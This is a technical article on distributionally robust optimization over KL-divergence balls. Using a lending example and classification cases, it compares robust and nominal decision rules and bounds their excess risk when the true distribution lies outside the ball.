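# Robust and nominal decision rules when the true distribution lies outside the KL ball

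## Risk, excess risk and the KL ball

Distributionally robust optimization is a method for making decisions or fitting statistical models without knowing the exact probability distribution of the data. An ordinary learner picks the decision with the lowest average loss under a single distribution, usually an estimate from past data. A distributionally robust learner instead chooses a set of distributions that might be true, called the uncertainty set (or "ambiguity set" in many papers). It finds the highest average loss each decision could have within that set, then picks the decision for which this value is lowest. *Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann, 2024) traces the idea to Herbert Scarf's 1958 study of a newsvendor who knows only the mean and variance of demand. More recent sets contain every distribution within some distance of a reference distribution.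 When that distance is measured by Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, the set is called a KL ball.

If the true distribution belongs to the uncertainty set, the robust learner's average loss cannot exceed the worst case computed in advance. This guarantee no longer holds when the set is misspecified, meaning that the true distribution lies outside it. It is then unclear what the robust learner can still guarantee, or whether a learner who trusted the estimate would have done better.

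### A lender with two kinds of loan

Suppose a lender's records show that 5% of past borrowers defaulted. The lender is entering a new market, where applicants may differ from past borrowers, and must pick one product for all of them. An unsecured loan costs the lender nothing if the borrower repays and 1 (the amount lent) if the borrower defaults. A secured loan has collateral that covers any default, but paperwork and lost business cost the lender 0.10 per applicant whether or not the borrower defaults.

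Write L(d, Z) for the loss of decision d on case Z, here an applicant together with the outcome of the loan. The risk of d under a distribution Q is its expected loss,

R(d; Q) = E_Q[L(d, Z)].

The nominal distribution P0 is the lender's model of applicants, in which 5% default. Under P0, the unsecured loan has risk 0.05 and the secured loan has risk 0.10. The nominal rule chooses the decision with the lowest risk under P0, so it offers the unsecured loan. When P0 puts equal weight on each past case in the sample, the nominal rule is empirical risk minimisation, the standard way to train a machine-learning model.

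Now suppose that 20% of the new applicants default. This is the true distribution P, the one on which the lender actually makes or loses money. The unsecured loan has risk 0.20 under P and the secured loan still 0.10. Excess risk compares a decision with the best one available under P:

excess risk of d = R(d; P) − min over d′ of R(d′; P).

The nominal rule's excess risk is 0.10. A lender who had offered the secured loan would have had zero excess risk but would still have lost 0.10 per applicant.

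The robust rule chooses the decision with the lowest worst-case risk,

W(d) = max over Q in the uncertainty set of R(d; Q).

To compute W, the lender needs a set, and so a way to measure how far one distribution is from another.

### KL divergence, total variation and Pinsker's inequality

The KL divergence of Q from P0 is the expected logarithm of the density ratio, with the expectation under Q:

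KL(Q‖P0) = E_Q[log(dQ/dP0)].

For finitely many outcomes, the KL divergence is the sum of q log(q/p0) over the outcomes, where q and p0 are the probabilities that the two distributions assign to an outcome and log is the natural logarithm. It is zero when the distributions agree and positive otherwise. For the lender, D = KL(P‖P0) = 0.20 log(0.20/0.05) + 0.80 log(0.80/0.95), which is about 0.140.

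The KL ball of radius ρ contains every Q with KL(Q‖P0) ≤ ρ, so the nominal distribution P0 is the second argument. Swapping the arguments gives KL(P0‖P) ≈ 0.094. The swapped order also defines a different set, which Kuhn and colleagues call the likelihood ambiguity set and treat separately.

The direction of the divergence also determines whether distributions in the ball can give positive probability to events that have probability zero under P0. A distribution Q is absolutely continuous with respect to P0 if every event with probability zero under P0 also has probability zero under Q. If Q is not absolutely continuous with respect to P0, KL(Q‖P0) is infinite, so no KL ball around P0 contains Q, however large its radius. The reversed divergence, KL(P0‖Q), can be finite when Q adds outcomes that P0 lacks, but it is infinite when Q gives probability zero to an event that has positive probability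 under P0.

A more literal measure of distance is total variation (TV), the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to any one event. Between the lender's P0 and P it is 0.15. Pinsker's inequality links the two measures:

TV(P, P0) ≤ √(D/2).

Hu and Hong (2013), in *Kullback-Leibler Divergence Constrained Distributionally Robust Optimization*, use Pinsker's inequality in the equivalent form 2·TV² ≤ D. For the lender, D is 0.26, and 2·TV² is well below that. When D is 2 or more, the inequality doesn't restrict total variation, because total variation never exceeds 1.

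Pinsker's inequality turns a divergence into a limit on how much risk can change. If the loss lies in [0, B], the risk of d under P equals the integral of the probability P(L > t) as t runs from 0 to B. Replacing P by P0 changes each of those probabilities by at most TV(P, P0). Therefore

|R(d; P) − R(d; P0)| ≤ B · TV(P, P0) ≤ B√(D/2).

This holds for every decision and every P, and no ball enters into it.

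The inequality runs in one direction only. Suppose that one new applicant in a thousand has no credit file and that P0 gives such applicants probability zero. Total variation can then be as small as 0.001, yet D is infinite. If P0 instead gave them a probability of one in a million, D would be about 0.006. KL divergence is very sensitive to whether a model gives an event zero probability or just a small one.

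### The worst case over the ball

Finding W(d) looks hard, since the maximum runs over infinitely many distributions. It reduces to a minimisation over one positive number μ:

W(d) = min over μ > 0 of { μ log E0[exp(L/μ)] + μρ },

where E0 is the expectation under P0 and L is short for L(d, Z). Hu and Hong reach this formula by Lagrangian duality, treating the density ratio as the unknown. A shorter route uses only the fact that KL divergence is never negative.

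Fix μ and define a new distribution T by reweighting P0:

dT/dP0 = exp(L/μ) / E0[exp(L/μ)].

For any Q with finite divergence from P0, substituting this ratio into the definition of KL(Q‖T) gives

KL(Q‖T) = KL(Q‖P0) − E_Q[L]/μ + log E0[exp(L/μ)].

The left-hand side is at least zero. Multiplying by μ and rearranging,

E_Q[L] ≤ μ log E0[exp(L/μ)] + μ KL(Q‖P0).

Every Q in the ball has KL(Q‖P0) ≤ ρ, so its risk is at most μ log E0[exp(L/μ)] + μρ. This holds for every μ, including the one that minimizes the bound.

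It remains to show that some distribution in the ball attains the bound. Equality holds above exactly when Q = T. As μ falls from infinity towards zero, the divergence of T from P0 rises continuously from zero. If it reaches ρ at some μ, that T lies on the edge of the ball and attains the bound, so it is the worst distribution in the ball.

The exception is a ball large enough for the adversary to put all the probability on the highest loss. Hu and Hong show that this happens when P0 gives the highest loss a positive probability κ and ρ ≥ log(1/κ). The minimum is then at μ = 0, and the worst-case risk equals the highest loss. For the unsecured loan, κ is 0.05, so any ball of radius 3.0 or more includes a distribution under which every borrower defaults.

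With ρ = 0.05, the lender's calculation gives μ ≈ 0.94. The worst distribution multiplies the probability of default by about 2.64 and that of repayment by about 0.91, so the default rate is 13.2% and the worst-case risk of the unsecured loan is 0.132. The secured loan has the same loss for every borrower, so reweighting leaves its risk at 0.10, and the robust rule selects it. With any radius below about 0.021, the divergence at which the default rate reaches 10%, the robust rule would select the unsecured loan, as the nominal rule does.

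The multiplier μ is the rate at which worst-case risk rises with the radius. For example, increasing the radius of the lender's ball from 0.050 to 0.051 adds about 0.00094 to the worst-case risk of the unsecured loan.

The form of the worst distribution shows what sort of change a KL ball guards against. It reweights each case by a factor that depends only on the loss, so two applicants on whom the lender would lose the same amount get the same factor, however different they are otherwise. Hu and Hong point out that, when μ is positive, the worst distribution has the same support as P0. It also changes with the decision, so the robust learner does not prepare for a single bad distribution. The same exponential weights appear in economics. *Distributionally Robust Rational Inattention* (2026), which applies robustness to the theory of costly attention, uses them to give the worst-case prior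 belief under KL divergence.

The formula also makes the robust rule practical, because the learner can minimise over d and μ together. Hu and Hong show that this joint problem is convex whenever the loss is convex in d.

### Small radii and the Gaussian case

For a small ball the worst case takes a simpler form. Let m and v be the mean and variance of the loss under P0, and set t = 1/μ. To second order in t, log E0[exp(tL)] is tm + t²v/2. The quantity to minimise becomes

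m + tv/2 + ρ/t,

which is smallest at t = √(2ρ/v). The worst-case risk is then approximately

m + √(2ρv).

To leading order, the robust rule minimises nominal risk plus a penalty for the spread of the loss. The penalty is proportional to the square root of the ball's radius, so it is not negligible even for small balls. Cutting the radius to a quarter only halves the penalty.

Lam (2013), in *Robust Sensitivity Analysis for Stochastic Systems*, proves the expansion and gives the next term, ρ/3 times the third central moment of the loss divided by v. That term can matter for the lender's unsecured loan, because defaults are rare and costly, which skews the loss to the right. The loss has variance 0.0475, so at ρ = 0.05 the leading formula gives 0.119, below the exact 0.132. Lam's correction adds 0.015, which raises the estimate to 0.134.

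*Statistical Limit Theorems in Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2023) derives the same leading term for φ-divergences, which average a convex function φ of the density ratio and include KL as one case. According to *Decision-Theoretic Robustness for Network Models* (2026), a small φ-divergence ball of radius C behaves like a KL ball of radius C/φ″(1).

The agreement holds only to leading order. *Variance-based regularization with convex objectives* (2016) considers a ball of radius ρ/n around a sample of n cases, using a chi-square divergence defined as half the average squared deviation of the density ratio from 1. The worst case over this ball exceeds the sample mean by at most √(2ρs²/n), where s² is the sample variance, and is below that upper bound by at most a term of order 1/n. The worst case over a KL ball can exceed the bound, as the lender's 0.132 against 0.119 shows.

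The small-radius formula is exact when the loss is Gaussian. If L is normal with mean m and variance v under P0, then log E0[exp(tL)] equals tm + t²v/2, and the minimisation above gives m + √(2ρv) for every ρ. The reweighted distribution is also normal, with the same variance and a mean higher by √(2ρv). The divergence between two normals of equal variance v is the squared difference between their means divided by 2v, which here is ρ. Hu and Hong, and Kuhn and colleagues, both prove this for losses that are linear in Gaussian data.

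For a Gaussian loss, a radius of ρ = 0.05 allows the mean loss to rise by about a third of a standard deviation, and a radius of 0.5 allows a full one. The worst case is finite even though the loss is unbounded, because the Gaussian tail is light enough for E0[exp(L/μ)] to be finite. If the loss has a heavy right tail, the worst case is infinite over any KL ball, however small.

### How the truth comes to lie outside

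The lender's true distribution can fall outside the ball for quite different reasons, and a remedy for one may do nothing for another.

In the simplest case, the divergence is finite but exceeds ρ. The default rate rises from 5% to 20%, so D is 0.140, while the ball has radius 0.05. Every outcome in the new market also occurred in the old one, but in a different proportion. A ball of radius 0.14 would have contained the new distribution.

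No radius is large enough when the true distribution has support that P0 lacks. For example, if applicants without a credit file start to arrive and P0 gives them probability zero, D is infinite. Aigner-Horev, Rosenberg and Weiss (2026), in *The Sample Complexity of Distributionally Robust PAC Learning under Cressie–Read Divergences*, state the underlying property that, for the balls they study, an event that is impossible under the central distribution is impossible under every member of the set.

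An infinite D is more common than the example suggests. Suppose that P0 is the raw sample and that applicants' incomes vary continuously. A continuous true distribution puts all its probability on incomes that are not in the sample, so D is infinite even if the market has not changed. A KL ball around raw continuous data therefore never literally covers the true distribution, and any guarantee has to come from some other argument.

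Finally, the centre may have been a poor model from the start. *Prescriptive Learning of Linear Policies with Feasibility Guarantees for Binary Decision-Making* (2026) separates this from a shift at deployment, noting that an empirical distribution may approximate the truth badly and may also miss later changes. The lender's records might, for example, cover only applicants whom a cautious loan officer had approved, while the default rate among all applicants was already 20%. D is 0.140, as in the first case, even though the true distribution has not shifted. A bad centre can also make the divergence infinite.

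Whether more data will help depends on why P0 is wrong. If the only problem is a small sample, more records of the same kind will bring the centre closer to the truth, and the lender can shrink ρ. If the records leave out rejected applicants, or the lender has fitted the wrong family of distributions, more of the same records will make the lender more confident in a centre that is still wrong.

### Bounds on risk and bounds on excess risk

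Coverage gives the robust learner a bound on risk. If P lies in the ball and the robust rule chooses the decision r, then R(r; P) ≤ W(r). A bank that must hold capital against losses may want such a bound. But the bound does not show that r was a good choice, because another decision might have had a far lower risk under P.

To reach excess risk, let b be the best decision under P. The robust rule minimises W, so W(r) ≤ W(b). Chaining the inequalities gives

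R(r; P) − R(b; P) ≤ W(b) − R(b; P).

The right-hand side is the amount by which the best decision's worst-case risk exceeds its true risk. A larger ball is more likely to contain P, but it also increases this difference. When P is outside the ball, the first inequality, R(r; P) ≤ W(r), can fail, and the argument then no longer holds.

The lender's two choices at ρ = 0.05 show how little the two kinds of bound need have to do with each other:

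| True default rate | D | In the ball? | Risk, nominal rule (unsecured) | Risk, robust rule (secured) | Excess risk, nominal | Excess risk, robust |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | 0.051 | No | 0 | 0.10 | 0 | 0.10 |
| 5% | 0 | Yes | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0 | 0.05 |
| 12% | 0.038 | Yes | 0.12 | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0 |
| 20% | 0.140 | No | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0 |

The robust rule's risk never exceeds the promised 0.10, whether P is inside the ball or outside it. The secured loan is an extreme case, since few real decisions have a risk that doesn't depend on the default rate at all. The rule's excess risk still reaches 0.10, its highest value, in a world where nobody defaults. There P lies outside the ball in a harmless direction, and the learner didn't need the protection. In the last row P lies outside in the harmful direction, and the robust rule does better than the nominal rule by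 the same margin. Knowing that P is outside the ball is therefore not enough to tell which rule does better.

Low excess risk does not by itself mean low risk. A lender can have zero excess risk and still go bankrupt in a recession so deep that every available loan loses heavily.

For a fixed P, the best achievable risk does not depend on the learner's rule, so the difference between two rules' excess risks equals the difference between their risks. However, a smaller upper bound on one rule's risk does not show that the rule has lower risk, because the other rule's risk may be far below its own bound.

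The literature also uses "excess risk" for other quantities, so results are easy to misread. Aigner-Horev and colleagues study "robust excess risk", the chosen decision's worst-case risk minus the lowest possible worst-case risk. A rule that minimises W exactly has zero robust excess risk whatever P is, even in the first row of the table, where its excess risk under P is 0.10.

*Structured Credal Learning* (2026), which calls its sets of distributions credal sets, bounds the trained model's risk under a new distribution minus the best possible risk under the training distribution. For the nominal rule at a 20% default rate, this difference is 0.15. Of this, 0.10 is excess risk as defined above, and the other 0.05 is the increase in risk that even a lender who chooses perfectly would face in the new market.

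## The case for the nominal rule

A learner who trusts the nominal model still has a guarantee when that model is wrong, and the guarantee doesn't require the true distribution to lie in any particular set. In some problems, adding a KL ball has no effect, and in others it makes the decision slightly worse.

### A bound that needs no radius

Let a be the decision that the nominal rule chooses and b the best decision under P. Adding and subtracting their nominal risks splits the excess risk of a into three parts:

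R(a; P) − R(b; P) = [R(a; P) − R(a; P0)] + [R(a; P0) − R(b; P0)] + [R(b; P0) − R(b; P)].

The middle bracket is at most zero, because a has the lowest risk under P0. Each outer bracket is at most the largest gap between true and nominal risk over all decisions. Therefore

excess risk of a ≤ 2 · max over d of |R(d; P) − R(d; P0)|.

For a loss in [0, B], every such gap is at most B · TV(P, P0), and Pinsker's inequality turns total variation into divergence:

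excess risk of a ≤ 2B · TV(P, P0) ≤ √2 · B · √D.

Xue and Sun (2024), in *Distributionally Robust Performative Prediction*, prove a version of this bound for models whose deployment changes the data they receive. They give the constant √2·B for a loss with absolute value at most B. Such a loss can range from −B to B, an interval of length 2B, so the constant should be 2√2·B.

The nominal rule's bound doesn't depend on the radius ρ. It weakens gradually as D grows, whereas the robust learner's guarantee can fail as soon as P leaves the ball. A learner must know D to compute the nominal bound, but a robust learner must also know D to tell whether P is in the ball.

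The bound is loose for the lender. At a true default rate of 20%, D is 0.140 and the bound is 0.53, while the nominal rule's actual excess risk is 0.10, the sum of the three brackets (0.15, −0.05 and 0). The bound leaves out the unsecured loan's advantage of 0.05 under the nominal distribution. It also allows the secured loan's risk to change as much as the unsecured loan's, although the secured loan's risk doesn't change at all. Finally, it uses Pinsker's upper limit of 0.26 on the total variation, which is actually 0.15.

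The bound is useful only for small shifts. Excess risk cannot exceed B, so the bound is uninformative once D reaches 1/2, and guaranteeing an excess risk of at most 0.05B requires D to be at most 0.00125. For small D, however, no smaller constant in the bound would hold for every problem, as a later example shows.

The two earlier forms of the bound can still be informative when D is infinite, as it is when P0 gives zero probability to applicants without a credit file. If such applicants make up one in a thousand and nothing else has changed, the total variation distance is 0.001, so the nominal rule's excess risk is at most 0.002.

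If P0 is a raw sample of continuous data, total variation is 1 and only the first form, which uses the risk gaps directly, is useful. Those gaps can still be small. For a list of K decisions and n independent draws from P, every gap is below B√(log(2K/δ)/(2n)) with probability at least 1 − δ, by Hoeffding's inequality (a standard bound on how far a sample average strays from its mean). With two loans, 10,000 records and δ = 0.05, the gaps are at most 0.015 and the excess risk is at most 0.03.

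### When the ball cannot change the choice

Many classification problems use the 0-1 loss, which is 1 for a mistake and 0 otherwise, so the risk is the error rate. Under this loss, the robust and nominal rules choose the same classifier.

To see why, take a classifier with nominal error rate e. The cheapest way for an adversary to raise the error rate to q is to multiply the probability of every misclassified case by q/e and that of every other case by (1 − q)/(1 − e). This costs a divergence of

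k(q, e) = q log(q/e) + (1 − q) log((1 − q)/(1 − e)).

The worst-case error is the largest q for which k(q, e) ≤ ρ.

If a second classifier has a higher nominal error, raising its error to a given rate q takes less KL divergence than it does for the first, because the derivative of k with respect to e, (e − q)/(e(1 − e)), is negative whenever q is above e. An adversary who uses the whole radius to raise the first classifier's error to q can therefore raise the second's to q with some radius left over, and can use the remainder to raise it further. Worst-case error thus rises strictly with nominal error until the worst-case error reaches 1.

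For example, let the nominal errors be 0.10 and 0.12 and the radius ρ be 0.02. The first classifier's worst-case error is about 0.165, since k(0.165, 0.10) ≈ 0.020, and the second's is about 0.190. The difference between the classifiers is slightly wider than under the nominal distribution, but their order is the same, and no other radius reverses it. Once ρ reaches log(1/0.10), about 2.30, both worst-case errors equal 1 and the robust rule ranks the classifiers equally.

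Hu and Hong prove that, in any problem where the aim is to minimise the probability of a bad event, a decision that minimises the nominal probability also minimises the worst-case probability over a KL ball of any radius ρ. The converse holds as long as the lowest nominal probability is below exp(−ρ). *Does Distributionally Robust Supervised Learning Give Robust Classifiers?* (Hu, Niu and colleagues, 2016) extends the result to classification with any f-divergence (another name for φ-divergence), and shows that it also holds when the learner computes both risks from a sample. A learner who tunes a model's settings by worst-case error will therefore end up with the settings that minimise ordinary error.

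If the two rules choose the same classifier, they have the same excess risk under every P, whether or not P is inside the ball. The robust learner gets an upper bound on error that holds whenever P is inside the ball, but the nominal learner can compute the same bound after choosing the classifier.

The ball does matter when a classifier's error has to stay below a fixed limit. Hu and Hong calculate how low the nominal error must be to keep the worst-case error at or below 10%. The maximum nominal error is 6.29% at a radius of 0.01, 1.66% at a radius of 0.1, and less than two in a million at a radius of 1. A learner might reject every available classifier for missing the limit, but would have no reason to rank them differently.

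All of this depends on every mistake having the same loss. The lender's two rules could disagree because the secured loan has a loss of 0.10 whatever happens, which is neither 0 nor 1. Unequal losses can also make the rules disagree in classification. Suppose a missed fraud has a loss of 5 and a false alarm has a loss of 1. One detector raises false alarms on 12% of cases and misses no fraud, so its nominal risk is 0.12. Another misses fraud in 2% of cases and raises no false alarms, so its nominal risk is 0.10, and the nominal rule picks it. Over a ball of radius 0.02, false alarms can rise to 19.0% for the first detector and missed frauds to about 5.4% for the second, which gives worst-case risks of 0.19 and 0.27. The robust rule therefore picks the first detector.

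### Training on a surrogate loss

But 0-1 loss is too hard to optimise, so practitioners train classifiers on a smoother substitute, called a surrogate loss. Under a surrogate, the two rules can choose different classifiers.

Hu and colleagues prove two further theorems about this. The first assumes that the learner knows the training distribution and can choose any function. For standard surrogates, such as logistic loss and cross-entropy, robust training then has a solution that makes exactly the same predictions as the best classifier for the training distribution. These assumptions are strong, since real learners have limited data and a restricted class of models. The second theorem doesn't need them, but it applies only to models with a single numerical output. It shows that any solution robust training settles on is one that ordinary training could also settle on with a steeper loss,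 which puts extra weight on the cases with the largest losses.

For a KL ball, the steeper loss follows from the formula for the worst case. With μ at its optimal value, minimising μ log E0[exp(L/μ)] + μρ over classifiers is the same as minimising E0[exp(L/μ)]. The margin of a case is the classifier's score multiplied by the true label, +1 or −1, so it is positive when the classifier is correct. The logistic loss is log(1 + exp(−margin)). If μ is 1, exponentiating it gives 1 + exp(−margin), which is the exponential loss plus a constant. The exponential loss is another ordinary surrogate for error rate, but it is more sensitive to outliers than the logistic loss.

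So the rules can differ, but the difference need not make the classifier more robust in the sense that matters at deployment. Consider two classifiers:

| | Margins | Error rate | Mean logistic loss | Worst-case logistic loss, ρ = 0.05 | Worst-case error rate, ρ = 0.05 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Confident | 3 on 95% of cases, −3 on 5% | 5% | 0.199 | 0.445 | 13% |
| Hesitant | 1.8 on 90% of cases, −0.2 on 10% | 10% | 0.217 | 0.286 | 21% |

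The nominal rule picks the confident classifier, while the robust rule picks the hesitant one because its mistakes incur less logistic loss. The robust rule's choice has a higher error rate both under P0 and in the worst case.

Robust training on a surrogate can also help. Suppose the alternative to the confident classifier labels every case correctly but with a margin of only 0.6. Its logistic loss is 0.437 on every case, so the nominal rule rejects it, while the robust rule accepts it (0.437 against 0.445) and makes no mistakes. However, the KL guarantee applies to the surrogate and doesn't carry over to the error rate.

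Hu and colleagues accept that the reply is stronger in regression, where the learner often trains and tests with the same loss. There the steeper loss may give robustness in the test loss, though it also makes the fit very sensitive to outliers.

### Shifts that move whole groups

Hu and colleagues blame part of the problem on the freedom the ball gives the adversary, who can single out exactly the cases that a classifier gets wrong. They instead have the user sort the data into groups, such as class labels, subtypes of a disease, or the places where the data were collected. The adversary may change each group's share of the data, within a divergence limit, but not the distribution inside any group.

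This restriction can reverse the ranking of the classifiers with nominal errors of 0.10 and 0.12. Suppose that 10% of cases come from a small region. The first classifier errs on 55% of cases there and 5% elsewhere, which averages to 0.10. The second errs on 12% everywhere. With a radius of 0.02, the adversary can raise the small region's share to 16.5%, which raises the first classifier's error to only about 0.13. The second classifier's error stays at 0.12, so a learner who guards against changes in regional shares prefers the second classifier. If the small region's share grows to 30%, the first classifier errs on 20% of cases. The nominal rule and the ordinary KL rule would both have chosen the first classifier, so each would have an excess risk of 0.08.

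In their experiments, Hu and colleagues trained linear classifiers by the nominal rule, over a KL ball of radius 0.5, and over a set of the same radius restricted to group shares. They averaged the results over 50 random splits of the data. Some of their error rates, in percent:

| Data and groups | Ordinary error: nominal | KL ball | Group set | Worst error over group shares: nominal | KL ball | Group set |
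| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Adult, by class | 15.3 | 15.4 | 18.7 | 30.4 | 30.4 | 19.1 |
| Blood, by class | 22.4 | 26.7 | 33.4 | 62.3 | 53.5 | 36.7 |
| Letter, by sub-category | 17.5 | 28.0 | 34.2 | 52.1 | 60.1 | 43.0 |
| MNIST, by sub-category | 13.3 | 13.7 | 17.3 | 22.6 | 23.2 | 19.9 |

Training over the KL ball gave a higher average ordinary error than the nominal rule in all twelve comparisons, and a lower worst error over group shares in only two. Because worst-case error over the ball rises with ordinary error, the classifiers trained over the ball also had a higher worst-case error over it when performance was measured by mistakes instead of the surrogate loss.

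These results are stronger evidence against the KL ball in classification than for the nominal model. The group-based rule had a much lower worst error on most of the data sets, but its ordinary error was higher. It also had an advantage because the test used the same groups and radius as its training. The shifts were reweightings of held-out data, so the experiments don't show how any of the three rules would do on data from a different time or place.

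### No first-order gain when the data come from P

A learner might use a ball to protect against sampling error even when there is no shift at deployment. *On the Impossibility of Statistically Improving Empirical Optimization* (Lam, 2021) shows that this protection brings no first-order gain in smooth problems with plenty of data.

Take a decision that can vary smoothly, such as an interest rate, and let x* be its best value under P. The learner has n independent draws from P. Empirical optimisation, which is the nominal rule with the sample as P0, misses x* by about Y/√n, where Y is a normal variable with mean zero. Adding a small ball or penalty of size λ moves the decision by a further λK, for some constant K. Near x* the excess risk is half the curvature h of the risk times the squared distance, so in one dimension it is

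(h/2)(Y/√n + λK)² = hY²/(2n) + hλ²K²/2 + hλKY/√n.

The first term is the excess risk of empirical optimisation alone, and the second is positive. The third averages to zero, even among samples with the same value of Y², because Y is as likely to be negative as positive. The modification therefore raises both the average excess risk and its variability.

If λ shrinks faster than 1/√n, the modification makes no difference to leading order. If it shrinks more slowly, the second term dominates and the modified rule is clearly worse. If it shrinks at exactly the rate 1/√n, both extra terms are of the same order as the first.

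For a KL ball, √ρ takes the place of λ because the small-radius penalty grows with √ρ. A ball with radius proportional to 1/n therefore moves the decision by about as much as sampling error does. A shift of one standard error doubles the average excess risk, and a shift of half a standard error raises it by a quarter.

Lam's theorem covers the expected value of any non-decreasing convex function of n times the excess risk, not just the average. In the large-sample limit, this expected value is no higher for empirical optimisation than for the modified rule. A learner who especially dislikes large losses therefore has no reason to prefer the ball either. The theorem assumes that the number of decision variables is fixed, that the decision responds smoothly to the data and to λ, that λ goes to zero, and that the modification moves the decision in a direction that affects risk. It applies to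 regularisation and Wasserstein balls (which are defined by how far probability has to move) as well as to KL balls.

The theorem's assumptions exclude many cases. Lam points to small samples, problems with many variables, and non-smooth problems, where a chi-square ball can sometimes make excess risk fall at the rate 1/n instead of 1/√n. The lender's choice between two loans is not smooth, so the theorem doesn't cover it. The theorem also doesn't rule out a robust learner getting a reliable upper bound on risk.

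The small-sample exception is modest. *A data-driven approach to beating SAA out-of-sample* (Gotoh, Kim and Lim, 2021) studies smooth problems with a φ-divergence penalty and shows that some small departure from empirical optimisation (also called sample average approximation, or SAA) generally raises the expected reward on new data. But the gain is only of order 1/n², and the departure may have to be optimistic, planning for a favourable distribution rather than a bad one. In a simulated inventory problem with 30 observations, empirical optimisation earned 189 on average, no robust rule tested earned more, and an optimistic rule earned 193. It is also hard to use the data to choose the right departure. With 15 observations, resampling the data (the bootstrap) gave the correct sign, robust or optimistic, in only 49% of trials.

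Gotoh and colleagues think the real benefit of robustness is that it makes the decision less sensitive to errors in the nominal model. In their setting, a small amount of robustness δ lowers the in-sample variance of the reward in proportion to δ, but lowers its in-sample mean only in proportion to δ². That trade can be worthwhile if the distribution later changes.

Lam's theorem doesn't cover distribution shift, because it concerns risk under the distribution that produced the data. Suppose the best interest rate in the new market is s points above the best rate in the old one. Even with unlimited data, empirical optimisation sets the rate s points too low and has an excess risk of hs²/2, where h is now the curvature of risk in the new market. If using a ball changes the rate by m points, the excess risk becomes h(m − s)²/2, which is lower whenever m lies between 0 and 2s. For example, if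 the old rate is one point too low, raising it by less than two points reduces the excess risk, while any cut increases it.

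## The case for the KL ball, inside and outside its radius

If the true distribution P lies in the ball, the risk of the robust rule's choice r cannot exceed W(r), which the learner can compute in advance. The learner cannot compute the nominal rule's bound, because it depends on the unknown D.

Every decision d has such a ceiling, W(d), and the robust rule picks the decision r with the lowest one. No other rule can guarantee a lower risk to a learner who knows only that P is in the ball, because for any decision d, some distribution in the ball gives a risk of W(d), which is at least W(r).

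### Overshoot and conservatism

To bound excess risk as well, let b again be the best decision under P. Adding and subtracting worst-case risks splits the excess risk into three parts:

R(r; P) − R(b; P) = [R(r; P) − W(r)] + [W(r) − W(b)] + [W(b) − R(b; P)].

The middle bracket is at most zero, because r has the lowest worst-case risk. Therefore

excess risk of r ≤ [R(r; P) − W(r)] + [W(b) − R(b; P)].

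The first bracket is the overshoot, the amount by which the true risk of r exceeds its ceiling. It is zero or negative when P is in the ball. The second is the conservatism gap, the amount by which the best decision's ceiling exceeds its actual risk. A learner with a large ball incurs this gap even if P0 is the true distribution.

Suppose the lender uses a ball of radius 0.05 and the default rate in the new market is still 5%. The unsecured loan is then the best choice, with a true risk of 0.05 and a ceiling of 0.132, so the cost of conservatism is 0.082. The secured loan has a true risk equal to its ceiling of 0.10, so there is no overshoot and the bound is 0.082. The actual excess risk is 0.05, lower than the bound because the bound leaves out the middle bracket, which is −0.032.

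### Risk above the ceiling

Once P leaves the ball, the overshoot can be positive. One way to limit it is to compare P with the members of the ball. Every member Q satisfies R(r; Q) ≤ W(r), so for a loss in [0, B]

R(r; P) − W(r) ≤ R(r; P) − R(r; Q) ≤ B · TV(P, Q) ≤ B√(KL(P‖Q)/2).

The learner may choose the Q that minimises the right-hand side. Xue and Sun include this term in their Proposition C.1, with twice the constant because they let the loss range from −B to B. The overshoot thus depends on P's distance from the nearest member of the ball, not from the centre.

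The distance from P to the ball is easy to bound when the data are Gaussian and only their mean shifts. Let P0 have mean 0 and variance v, and let P have mean √(2vD) and the same variance. The ball contains the Gaussian with mean √(2vρ) and variance v, and the divergence of P from that Gaussian is (√D − √ρ)². Some non-Gaussian member may be closer. With ρ = 0.02 and D = 0.08, the divergence of P from the closest member is at most 0.02, so the true risk of any decision exceeds its worst-case risk over the ball by at most 0.1B. It exceeds the decision's nominal risk by at most 0.2B.

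If D is infinite, the divergence of P from every member of the ball is infinite too, but the total variation version can still help. For example, if one applicant in a thousand has no credit file and nothing else has changed, the overshoot is at most 0.001B.

The formula for the worst case provides another limit, which doesn't require a bounded loss. Let μ be the multiplier for decision d at radius ρ, and suppose that μ is positive and D is finite. Then

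R(d; P) ≤ μ log E0[exp(L/μ)] + μD, as for any distribution with divergence D from P0;

W(d) = μ log E0[exp(L/μ)] + μρ, because μ attains the minimum;

R(d; P) ≤ W(d) + μ(D − ρ), by substituting the second line into the first.

Computing W also gives the learner μ. Worst-case risk is a concave function of the radius, and this bound is its tangent at ρ. The bound also holds inside the ball, where it is tighter than W. The secured loan has a constant loss, so μ is zero and no shift with finite D can cause an overshoot.

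If the loss is standard normal under P0 and ρ = 0.02, the ceiling is √(2ρ) = 0.2 and the multiplier is 1/√(2ρ) = 5. At D = 0.08, the bound is 0.2 + 5 × 0.06 = 0.5, while the highest risk possible at that divergence is √(2D) = 0.4. The bound is therefore 25% too high when D is four times ρ, and it is about five times the highest possible risk when D is a hundred times ρ.

For the lender's unsecured loan, with ρ = 0.05, the two approaches give these upper limits on risk:

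| True default rate | True risk | W + μ(D − ρ) | W + nearest-member bound |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 15% | 0.150 | 0.151 | 0.158 |
| 20% | 0.200 | 0.217 | 0.226 |
| 50% | 0.500 | 0.866 | 0.573 |

The linear bound is better than the nearest-member bound just outside the ball but worse far from it. The lender can also use the linear bound to find how wrong ρ can be before the loss becomes too large. If the lender can survive a loss of 0.15 per applicant, the unsecured loan is safe for any D up to 0.05 + (0.150 − 0.132)/0.94, or about 0.069. The exact limit is 0.070.

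### A term missing from the published bound

The gap due to conservatism, W(b) − R(b; P), remains. For a small ball, W(b) exceeds the nominal risk R(b; P0) by about √(2ρv), where v is now the variance of the best decision's loss under P0. When the true distribution is inside the ball, Xue and Sun bound the excess risk by √(ρv) plus smaller terms (their Proposition 3.3). When it is outside, they add the nearest-member term.

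The constant is too small by a factor of √2, although the Gaussian example includes that factor. The larger problem is that the last step of both proofs replaces W(b) − R(b; P) with W(b) − R(b; P0). This drops R(b; P0) − R(b; P), the amount by which the best decision b does better under the truth P than under the model P0. This amount is often positive, since b is the decision that does best under P.

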